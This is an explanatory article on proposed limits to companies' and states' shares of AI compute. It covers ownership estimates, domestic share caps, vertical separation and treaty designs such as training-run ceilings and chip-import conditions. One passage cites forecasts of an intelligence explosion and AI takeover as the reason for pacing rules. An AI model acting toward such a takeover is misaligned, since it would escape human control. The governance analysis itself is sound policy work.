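# Limits on shares of AI computing power: companies, states and international pools

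## What a limit on compute shares is, and who holds the compute now

Limits on shares of AI computing power are proposed rules that would stop any one company or state from holding too much of the hardware used for advanced AI. Some proposals would limit companies within a single country. Others would have states agree to limits, or pool the hardware in a body that several states govern together. A rival view is that one group of countries should stay ahead. Governments are a difficulty for all of these positions, because a limit written for companies may not cover hardware that a state owns, pays for or can take over.

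Compute means both the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems and the calculation they supply. A training run, in which a model learns from data, may use thousands of chips at once. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Frontier compute is compute of the kind and scale used for the most capable systems.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is much easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can keep them from a buyer, whereas anyone who has data, an algorithm or a finished model can pass on a copy and keep the original. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because they sit in big buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A handful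 of firms dominate key steps in making them, including chip design and the lithography that prints the finest circuits. This concentration makes chips easier to count, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging and the research group Epoch AI can track them from there through customs records.

Because chips differ widely in speed, computing power is usually counted in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough. Epoch AI notes that it ignores differences in memory and in the speed at which data moves, and that it works best for training.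 It can mislead when the chips are used to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity for that work grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, argues that the compute a region controls increasingly determines whether it can build advanced systems, run them at scale and keep the economic gains. It also argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cast AI as a strategic contest with China when he forecast that the US would have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure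 to shape the global balance of power.

Compute and power are less closely linked than such statements suggest. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little compute. A share of the world's chips is therefore a fair guide to who can work at the frontier, but it does not reliably show who can do harm with a small model.

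### The kinds of limit

A share cap limits any single holder to a stated fraction of a defined total. For example, it might bar any company from owning more than 25% of the AI compute in the United States. An absolute ceiling limits each holder to a fixed quantity, such as five million H100-equivalents per company, regardless of what others hold. A domestic cap is a limit that one country's law sets for companies in its jurisdiction, while a multilateral limit is one that several states agree on and apply to themselves. A multilateral limit may work through national allotments, which are the quantities or shares that the agreement assigns to each state. For example, a treaty might give Brazil 3% of the world total.

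An international pool is compute that a jointly governed body owns or controls. For example, forty governments could run one network of data centres and vote on who could use it. Vertical separation bars a company from operating in more than one layer of the AI industry, so a designer of AI chips could not also rent out computing over the internet (the cloud business) or build models.

A ceiling limits how much compute one holder can have, while a share cap limits only its fraction of the total and so allows any amount of growth as long as everyone else grows at the same rate. The two can set the same limit on the day they take effect, but they diverge as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a world stock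 near 20 million. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate too, it would reach 50 million in a year. A company that already held five million would have to stop buying under a ceiling of that size, and its share would fall to a tenth, whereas a 25% share cap would let it grow to 12.5 million.

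### Who holds the compute now

By a widely repeated estimate, the United States has 75% of frontier compute, China 15%, the European Union under 5% and everyone else 5%. For instance, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, repeats these figures and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The newest figures are lower for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the same release. That report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. China's share of computing power is smaller because its chips are weaker on average.

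Other counts differ, mostly for traceable reasons. Epoch AI's ownership data put Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but exclude chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that those chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of all the compute in China. That would make the Chinese total about two million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the world stock, which agrees with the customs-based figure.

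The choice of unit matters nearly as much. Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of electrical power, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports a much higher estimate from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who credits China with 21% of "global computing capacity" and the United States with 46%. That phrase may cover more than AI chips, so the estimate is a weak guide to frontier compute.

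| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUFG | Frontier AI compute, 2025–26 estimates | 75% | 15% | Under 5% (EU) |
| Epoch AI | AI compute acquired since 2022, by destination (October 2026) | 72% | About 10% | Not given |
| Epoch AI | AI compute by owner, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Not given |
| Europe 2031 | AI data-centre power in gigawatts | Not given | 11.5% | About 5% |
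| Li | "Global computing capacity" (September 2026) | 46% | 21% | Not given |

Errors are most likely in the Chinese column. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that its own Chinese data cover only verified systems and give a lower bound.

Among companies, ownership is concentrated in the "hyperscalers", the firms with the largest fleets of data centres. Google owned the most at the end of 2025, followed by Microsoft with just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with a little over one million. Epoch AI calculates that the five together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

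OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025: OpenAI about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory one million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have used the most. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the compute then in operation. All five developers together probably used less than half.

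A chip's location can differ from its owner's nationality. American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, so a chip in another country may have an American owner. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find a similar gap across the AI supply chain as a whole. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they record, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, and activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activity is enough to establish that a country's government is in control.

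Companies own most of this hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that their share of the total performance of large AI systems rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The remainder consists of systems with mixed ownership and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. Companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do, so the private share may be higher than these figures show.

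### One hundred units

The effect of a cap depends heavily on which total the percentage is taken from. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute: 75 in the United States, 15 in China, 5 in the European Union and 5 elsewhere. If an American law barred any company from owning more than 25% of the compute in the country, one company could own 18.75 units, more than there are in all of China. Four companies at that limit would own all the compute in the United States. Identical laws elsewhere would allow a Chinese company 3.75 units and a European one 1.25.

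The 25% cap is looser for American companies if it is measured against the world total, because each could then own 25 units and three of them could own all 75.

Suppose next that the 25% cap falls on states, as a fraction of the world total. The United States is now 50 units over, and the outcome depends on how it comes into line:

- If it hands 50 units to others, the world total stays at 100 and the United States keeps 25.
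- If it keeps its 75 units and waits for the others to grow, the world total must reach 300. Everyone else would have to go from 25 units to 225, a ninefold increase.
- If it switches hardware off, the total shrinks along with its holding. At 25 units it would still have half of a world total of 50. It reaches a quarter only at 8.3 units, and by then China's 15 units are 45% of what is left, so China is in breach as well. Both comply only when each is down to 5 units in a world of 20.

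An agreement on shares therefore has to fix its total at some date or specify which of these routes its drafters intend. The rule "no state may hold more than a quarter" allows a world total of 20 units or 300.

The same ambiguity affects real companies. Google owns five million H100-equivalents, about a third of the American total, assuming the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's 20 million. Google would therefore exceed a 25% cap on ownership of the domestic total, but would be roughly at the limit if the cap applied to the world total. OpenAI uses 1.7 million and owns almost none of them, so it would be below both caps whether the law counted ownership or use.

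### What vertical separation leaves open

Vertical separation would split Google into at least three companies, because it designs its own AI chips, rents out computing through its cloud business, and builds models at Google DeepMind. The company that kept the data centres would still own about five million H100-equivalents, and the rule would not stop it from buying more. In the world of 100 units, a single cloud company could own all 75 American units without breaking a separation law, as long as it neither made chips nor built models.

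Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories would give the cloud companies less reason to favour one customer over another. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its compute from Google, whose own laboratory competes with it. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already largely separate from the companies that own their hardware, and ownership of that hardware has still become more concentrated.

A rule about companies' lines of business also does not limit what a government may hold. State-backed compute comes in four forms. Compute is state-owned when a government or one of its agencies owns the chips. It is state-funded when public money pays for a substantial part of it but someone else owns it. It is state-directed when a government decides, through companies it controls, how the compute is used. It is open to takeover when a private owner runs it in ordinary times but the law already allows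 the government to requisition it. One data centre can fall into several of these categories at once.

An attribution rule determines whose share a given stock of compute counts toward, and the available statistics use a narrow one. The 15% public share in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is based on legal ownership alone. The paper classes a private system with heavy public funding as mixed, and it has no category for systems that a government directs or has the power to take over. Epoch AI warns that its "China" category means companies based in China and does not imply that the Chinese government owns the chips. Depending on the attribution rule, a government's holding may be a small fraction of the compute on its territory or nearly all of it.

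## The case for limits on companies within one country

Supporters of domestic limits base their case on the US Congress's legal authority over American companies, which own most of the world's AI compute. Congress could act without a treaty or waiting for China. American courts can already order a company to hand over its records and, in antitrust cases, to sell part of its business.

The case for a limit comes mainly from antimonopoly writers, who object to concentrated private power as well as high prices. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) argues that compute expands the economic and political power of the firms that have it. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania, describes how a cloud company can abuse its position by giving its own models better terms than a rival's, charging customers for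 leaving, or copying a product that a customer has built on its servers. An attack or mistake at one large provider can also shut down dozens of AI applications. The advantage of having compute tends to compound, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), because compute makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more hardware.

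Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, expect rules fixed in advance to work better for AI than ordinary antitrust lawsuits, in which the government has to wait for a harm and then prove it. A share cap would be such a rule, since a court would only have to decide whether a company had exceeded it.

Compute is suited to limits on companies because a court could transfer it more reliably than talent. Belfield (2023) points out in *Compute and Antitrust* that employees can quit after a forced transfer, whereas chips stay in the building when its owner changes.

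By Epoch AI's estimates, Google, Amazon and Microsoft owned about 11 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 55%. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, notes that the three companies hold two-thirds of the global cloud market. That popular statistic overstates the problem, because the cloud market includes ordinary data storage and business software.

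### What reformers have proposed

No published proposal appears to set a numerical limit on one company's share of a country's compute. The case for such a limit therefore has to combine the antimonopoly account of the problem, precedents from banking and telecommunications, and auditing methods that AI safety researchers designed for another purpose.

Most reformers want vertical separation. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) sets out Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's October 2026 plan to require every AI company to hold a federal charter. The charter would separate AI companies from the big technology companies, and the government could shut down a company that did not comply. When asked in December about Amazon Web Services, Jayapal said it would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, *Rep.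 Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026).

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes sample legislation for a similar split. The draft exempts "private clouds", meaning computing infrastructure that a company uses only for itself. Ramzanali acknowledges that Meta could therefore keep building AI data centres for its own models. This is a large exemption, because Meta has one of the five largest fleets. *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, part of the AI Now Institute's policy toolkit on data centres, goes further and suggests that the law might stop big technology companies from owning data centres.

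Some proposals do include numbers, but not for a company's share of computing power. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies give the US Treasury a permanent 50% equity stake. *An End to AI Competition*, a critical account from the American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and hand them over. That would change who profits from the company's chips without changing how many it has. *LLM Harms* (2025) discusses tradable permits for FLOP and a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, but these limit the amount of calculation, so a company could own any number of chips and still comply. The same paper says antitrust scholars have called for "compute quotas" modelled on limits in mobile telephony, but the titles of the two works it cites are about other subjects.

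Congress has so far shown little interest in any of this. It did not pass the bills that followed a House investigation of digital markets in 2020. In 2026, some senators tried instead to exempt AI from antitrust law, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

### How a share cap would work

Suppose Congress capped each company's holding at a fraction of the American total, and that this total was 15 million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The table applies two possible caps to Epoch AI's estimates of the five largest owners' holdings.

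| Company | Holding (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of 15 million | Excess under a 25% cap | Excess under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 33% | 1.25 million | 3.5 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 23% | None | 2 million |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 17% | None | 1 million |
| Meta | 2.25 | 15% | None | 0.75 million |
| Oracle | 1 | 7% | None | None |

A 25% cap would affect only Google. A 10% cap would force four companies to give up a combined 7.25 million units, nearly half the American total. Absorbing those units would take at least five new owners with almost 1.5 million each.

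The five fleets in the table add up to 95% of the total, which is too high because the fleets include chips in other countries while the total counts only chips in the United States. A law would have to count chips the same way in both figures. If it counted only chips on American soil, a company could avoid the limit by building abroad. Congress could prevent this by counting the worldwide fleets of American companies in both figures.

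The law would also need a standard way to add up different chips. Casper (2025) warns that rules based on compute or development cost need clear accounting standards, because regulators have not settled what to include. The H100-equivalent is a start, but a company whose chips have little memory could dispute a conversion that ignored memory, since it would overstate their power. Government machines could count towards the total, but the cap would not bind governments, because antitrust law does not apply to them.

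The date of measurement matters more for compute than for most things that governments measure. If the total stock grew to 2.5 times its size in a year, regulators who still used last year's figure would unintentionally turn a 25% cap into a 10% cap, because 25% of last year's total would be only 10% of this year's. To avoid this, they would need to measure the total every quarter or set each year's limit from a forecast.

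A 25% cap on each company's share guarantees at least four owners and a 10% cap at least ten, but neither number follows from economic theory. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) objects that nobody can know the "right" amount of concentration, and that markets with fewer firms do not reliably perform worse. Comparisons with other industries do not settle which percentage to choose. Ramzanali reports that the three largest airlines have 63% of the American market and the three largest broadband companies 68%, about the same as the share of the top three cloud computing companies, while the three largest banks have 35%.

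This is a good argument against calling any percentage the efficient one. It is weaker against a cap meant to limit political power, because legislators set such limits by judgement. Congress, for example, did not derive its 10% limit for banks from a theory of how many banks there should be.

**Affiliates and long leases.** A cap on legal ownership would be easy to avoid. Google could move 1.5 million of its five million H100-equivalents into a new company, sell that company to outside investors and lease the chips back for their whole working life. It would then own 3.5 million and comply with a 25% cap, but still control all five million. The AI Now Institute is already worried about similar financing arrangements. Its *Corporate Power* urges regulators to subpoena records of deals that use special-purpose vehicles (separate companies set up for a single transaction) to hide information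 from investors.

The attribution rule would therefore have to count leased chips. A workable version might count each chip once in the total but attribute it both to its owner and to anyone with the right to use it for more than a year. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, which does no harm if the aim is to include everyone with lasting control. OpenAI would count as holding about 11% of the American total. Long reservations should be included because the ability to book scarce capacity years ahead is one of the advantages that *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* identifies.

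**Growth and acquisition.** A share cap in American banking law shows what can go wrong. A 1994 statute, reproduced in ILSR's *Market Share Cap*, bars regulators from approving an interstate merger if the resulting bank and its affiliates would control more than 10% of all deposits in insured American institutions. A later provision, set out in Civic Source's *Section 1852*, bars a financial company from acquiring another if the combined company would have more than 10% of all financial companies' liabilities. It uses the total from the end of the previous year and has an exception for failing banks.

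Both limits apply only to mergers and acquisitions. A bank can pass 10% by attracting depositors, as JPMorgan Chase has done, without breaking either rule. A compute law that copied this approach would miss most of the problem. The five largest owners have raised their combined share mainly by buying new chips, and a merger rule would have stopped little or none of that increase.

Mobile operators once faced a stricter limit. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred any operator from holding more than 45 megahertz of the main mobile frequencies in one area, roughly a quarter of what was available, however it had obtained them. The FCC abolished the cap in 2003 and began to review deals case by case. An operator that would exceed a "screen" of about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area now gets a closer review but no automatic refusal. PYMNTS's *US Baer wants caps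 on spectrum division* reports that William Baer, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, backed firm caps before an auction planned for 2014, although they could have kept AT&T and Verizon from bidding on some frequencies.

Operators needed a licence from the FCC before they could use any spectrum, so the FCC knew every holding and could refuse to enlarge any of them. A compute regulator would lack this advantage, because anyone with the money can buy chips. A cap that covered growth would need something like the licence, such as a permit for very large purchases. Permits would be practical to check, at least for new hardware, because few companies design the chips.

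A permit system would also make the effect of a share cap clear. Under a 25% cap, a company at the limit could add one chip only after other companies had together added three. It could also breach the cap without buying anything, if a competitor went bankrupt and its chips left the country. The law would need a grace period for such cases.

A company over the cap would have to sell some of its computing power. If Google sold its surplus 1.25 million units to Microsoft, Microsoft would then exceed the cap. If Google sold to a foreign buyer, the American total would shrink too, so Google would have to sell 1.67 million units to get down to 25% of that total.

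Belfield suggests splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. Each half of Google's fleet would have about 17% of the American total. Ramzanali argues that shareholders would not necessarily lose from a break-up, since the parent company would exchange one asset for another and investors often value a conglomerate at less than its parts. But a court would have to check who ended up in control, because a founder who held most of the votes in the old company could get most of the votes in both new ones through a simple distribution of shares.

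Smaller firms might also struggle to run what they bought. Belfield put the cost of a new cloud region, a group of data centres that work together, at $10 billion in 2023. Sitaraman and Narechania themselves compare parts of the AI industry to public utilities, in which large scale lowers costs. Their proposed remedies include requiring large cloud companies to serve every customer on equal terms and creating a publicly owned alternative. Someone can therefore accept their diagnosis and still prefer a single well-regulated company to several competitors with higher costs.

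### Limits on how companies use compute

The most detailed recent work on domestic compute rules has a different aim. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, wants to slow the development of dangerous AI systems. In August 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four options for the US government:

- Companies could face a temporary ban on improving their best models. One way to enforce it would be to make them spend all their compute on serving customers.
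- They could have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. Only 5% would remain for everything else.
- They could use AI to automate AI research only if the models had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- They could have to keep the risk that outside assessors assign to their work below a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

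Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit is the best of these if the government implements it well, but they worry that a hostile or incompetent government could abuse a rule that depends on subjective judgements. The IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional version, in which companies would shift compute towards users or new applications only after automated AI research crossed a danger threshold.

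*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) describes how such limits could be audited. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the hours. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that do not, and publish the result. An independent auditor would verify it. To close a loophole, customer traffic that the company later trains on would count towards capabilities. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

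Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and have little confidence in any single detail of the plan. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to build something more durable, such as the international agreement in the project's scenario *AI 2040*.

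The 15% rule limits the share of its compute that a company can devote to capability research, but not how much compute it holds. A company with five million H100-equivalents could devote 750,000 to this research, while one with a million could devote 150,000. The larger company would keep its fivefold advantage, and if it doubled its compute, it could double the amount it used for research, so the rule might even encourage companies to buy more chips. It also would not reduce the number of chips that a company, or a government that took it over, could later switch back to research.

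The audits would still help enforce a share cap. The logs would record how much compute each company used, including rented chips, and the reports would cover idle hardware. A regulator would have to add records of ownership and of leases that had not yet begun.

### Foreign rivals and the loss of scale

Opponents of domestic limits argue that such limits would let China win. An American law binds companies under American jurisdiction, while Chinese companies can merge and their government can direct them to work together. On this view, a country that breaks up its strongest companies gives up its lead and gets no restraint from its rival in return.

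How much the United States would give up depends on the kind of limit. An absolute ceiling could do great damage. The United States has about 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%. If American law froze the country's compute while China's grew 2.5-fold each year, China would catch up in a little over two years. A cap on each company's share need not reduce the national total. If Google sold 1.25 million H100-equivalents to another American company, the United States would have as much compute as before.

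The more serious risk is to future investment. Smaller companies may not be able to raise the money to buy the chips that a cap would stop Google from buying. While advanced chips are scarce, someone would buy them, but the buyer might be in another country. Congress could reduce this risk by phasing the cap in and by letting a company exceed it temporarily if no domestic buyer came forward, though both measures would weaken the cap.

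A related objection is that frontier AI needs enormous scale. A cap of 25% of the American total would let a company hold 3.75 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. A 10% cap, or 1.5 million, would have constrained both OpenAI and Google DeepMind if the law counted the computing power a company uses. The objection is therefore sound against a low cap but weak against a high one, though a high cap would do less to spread power.

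Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that competition in AI often comes from companies that move into a new layer of the industry, as when OpenAI reportedly sought $7 trillion to develop its own chips and computing power. Vertical separation would forbid that kind of challenge to Nvidia, while a share cap would allow it, an advantage that antimonopoly writers seldom mention.

Supporters of competition also dispute the claim that size brings security. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that more competition among developers would keep the American industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and make the country more resilient to technological surprises. Narechania and Sitaraman think the present market structure may hold back innovation. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns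 Related to Generative AI* records the view that competition is thriving at every stage of development. The arguments for competition make it plausible that several strong companies would serve the country better than one, but they do not show that a divided industry could match a foreign government that put most of its national compute into a single project.

Lifland and colleagues answer the China objection by arguing that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This argument is persuasive as long as Chinese developers depend on American advances, but it weakens as they catch up. It also concerns the pace of research, so it gives no reason to think that China would buy fewer chips. Lifland and colleagues want international rules to replace domestic ones if feasible, and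 as early as possible.

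## The case for limits agreed among states

A domestic cap does not cover companies in other countries or the government that passed the law. A treaty could cover both. It would bind the state itself, so its armed forces, research laboratories and state-owned companies would have to keep to the limit along with private firms. Rival states would accept the limit at the same time, which would remove much of the worry that a country weakens itself by restraining its own industry.

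A pause also lasts longer when more countries join it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Whatever the exact delays, an agreement has to include every developer who could plausibly reach the frontier.

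### When restraint is rational

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, although politicians often describe AI as a race that no country can safely leave. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint requires each side to have enough confidence that the other is also under constraint.

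A simple game with invented numbers shows how much confidence "enough" might be. Suppose a government scores the four possible outcomes for its own country as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Racing against a rival who holds back scores 3 rather than 4 because an unsafe system could harm the country that built it. A government should hold back if it is sure its rival will (4 beats 3), and race if it is sure its rival will race (2 beats 0). If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. Two governments that each put the chance at 50% would both race and score 2, although both could have had 4. A treaty with inspections might raise their confidence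 above two-thirds, but a promise from one side is unlikely to.

The argument fails if a government would rather win the race than share in restraint. If winning is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. Inspections alone are then useless, and the treaty needs penalties heavy enough to make cheating worth less than the 4 from shared restraint. Much of the disagreement about treaties is therefore about how dangerous governments believe advanced AI is to the country that builds it first.

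### Ceilings on training runs

Most draft agreements limit the size of a training run but let countries own as many chips as they like. The simplest is a treaty for what its supporters call a global compute cap, which would ban developing any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of computation. Despite its name, the cap would not limit the world's stock of chips or any country's share of them. The parties would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate over an agency to enforce the ban.

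In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI models. A cap on running them matters because a finished model can work faster, or reason for longer, on more chips. Aguirre would enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips, like those in modern phones. Governments could begin with oversight and liability rules at home, but longer-term control would require international agreements.

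The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it produces something dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

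The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored site. The limit is so low because a larger cluster would reach the draft's thresholds for training runs sooner. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves half that speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, which requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, which is banned outright.

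A ceiling in FLOP becomes looser as algorithms improve. If better methods made each operation three times as effective every year, a training run at the limit four years from now would be equivalent to one 81 times as large today. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the ceiling to become more capable, perhaps much more. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify. This rule is far more intrusive than a limit on hardware because it applies to what scientists may study.

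*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments use computation as a stand-in for what models can do, although limiting those abilities would be more direct. Governments can measure the size of a planned training run before it starts, but they often discover a model's abilities only after its developer has trained or even released it.

### Conditions on buying chips

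Belfield proposes to control access to chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor each country's rules for frontier developers. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules. Members would begin with a registry that gave each of these chips a unique number, then add random audits and record each time a chip changed hands.

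The chip agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one in at least one respect. Each good that nuclear suppliers restrict has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many of the steps in making AI hardware are each done by only one to three companies.

This arrangement neither caps countries' holdings nor assigns them shares. A certified country could import as many chips as it could afford, so the United States could keep three-quarters of the world's compute and still comply fully. The agreement would also have less leverage over a country that can make its own chips. A refusal to sell would be a severe penalty for Brazil or France but a milder one for China, especially as Chinese factories improved.

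### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a more elaborate deal called Plan A. It is written as a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, describes the main steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace nearly all existing ones. They then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models there.

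Plan A limits what the models can do. Both countries raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. In the scenario, they raise it quickly in the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as able as the most gifted people. Researchers and the models then spend years working out how to make stronger systems safe.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons against a long halt in AI development. Arms-control agreements tend to break down eventually, as New START did between the United States and Russia. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its compute could build something dangerous in a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms would in time allow small clusters to do what now takes a giant data centre. Scher and colleagues also worry about technical progress, but would keep the limits in place for as long as it takes to solve the safety problem, potentially decades.

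Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, which can succeed only if governments are able to detect forbidden work in progress. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make all AI research public. This would allow dozens of companies in several countries to catch up with the frontier, and nobody could gain a lead from a secret discovery. But it would also give every improvement to anyone with a hidden cluster, a risk that is acceptable only if hidden clusters stay small.

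### Who may change the limit

| Proposal | What it limits | Who has to comply | Kind of limit | Who decides on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compute-cap treaty | Computation used to develop one system | Member states | One ceiling | The parties |
| Aguirre | Training and operation of AI systems | Developers and operators | A ceiling on each | National governments, later by agreement |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | All members, with pressure on other states | One set of ceilings | Executive Council, at first the US and China |
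| Belfield | Imports of advanced chips | States that import them | A condition of access | The agency certifies each country |
| AI Futures Project | Capability of models | The US and China, later others | One rising ceiling | The US and China together |

The last column matters most to countries outside the two leading powers. Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join but would give the Executive Council only two members at first, because a small group can change a threshold quickly. They expect to add other states with significant power or special leverage over AI later. Until then, India would have to obey a ceiling that the United States and China could lower without its consent. In return, it would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If these benefits did not persuade a reluctant state to join, members could impose sanctions.

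Plan A leaves more undecided. Other countries would be close to non-voting observers, and in return would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures. One of the plan's authors replied in the discussion that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that nations would have to handle disputes case by case.

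This is a serious gap in a plan built on a moving limit, because someone has to decide when the next increase is safe, and the two governments may disagree. If both must consent, either can block an increase, whether out of caution or to delay its rival for commercial reasons. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem only until better algorithms make the original number obsolete.

### One ceiling for all, or a share for each

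Two countries can obey the same ceiling on training runs while one has far more compute than the other. Suppose the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents and China has two million, roughly the amounts at the end of 2025, and both accept a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The table again assumes that chips work at half their top speed.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
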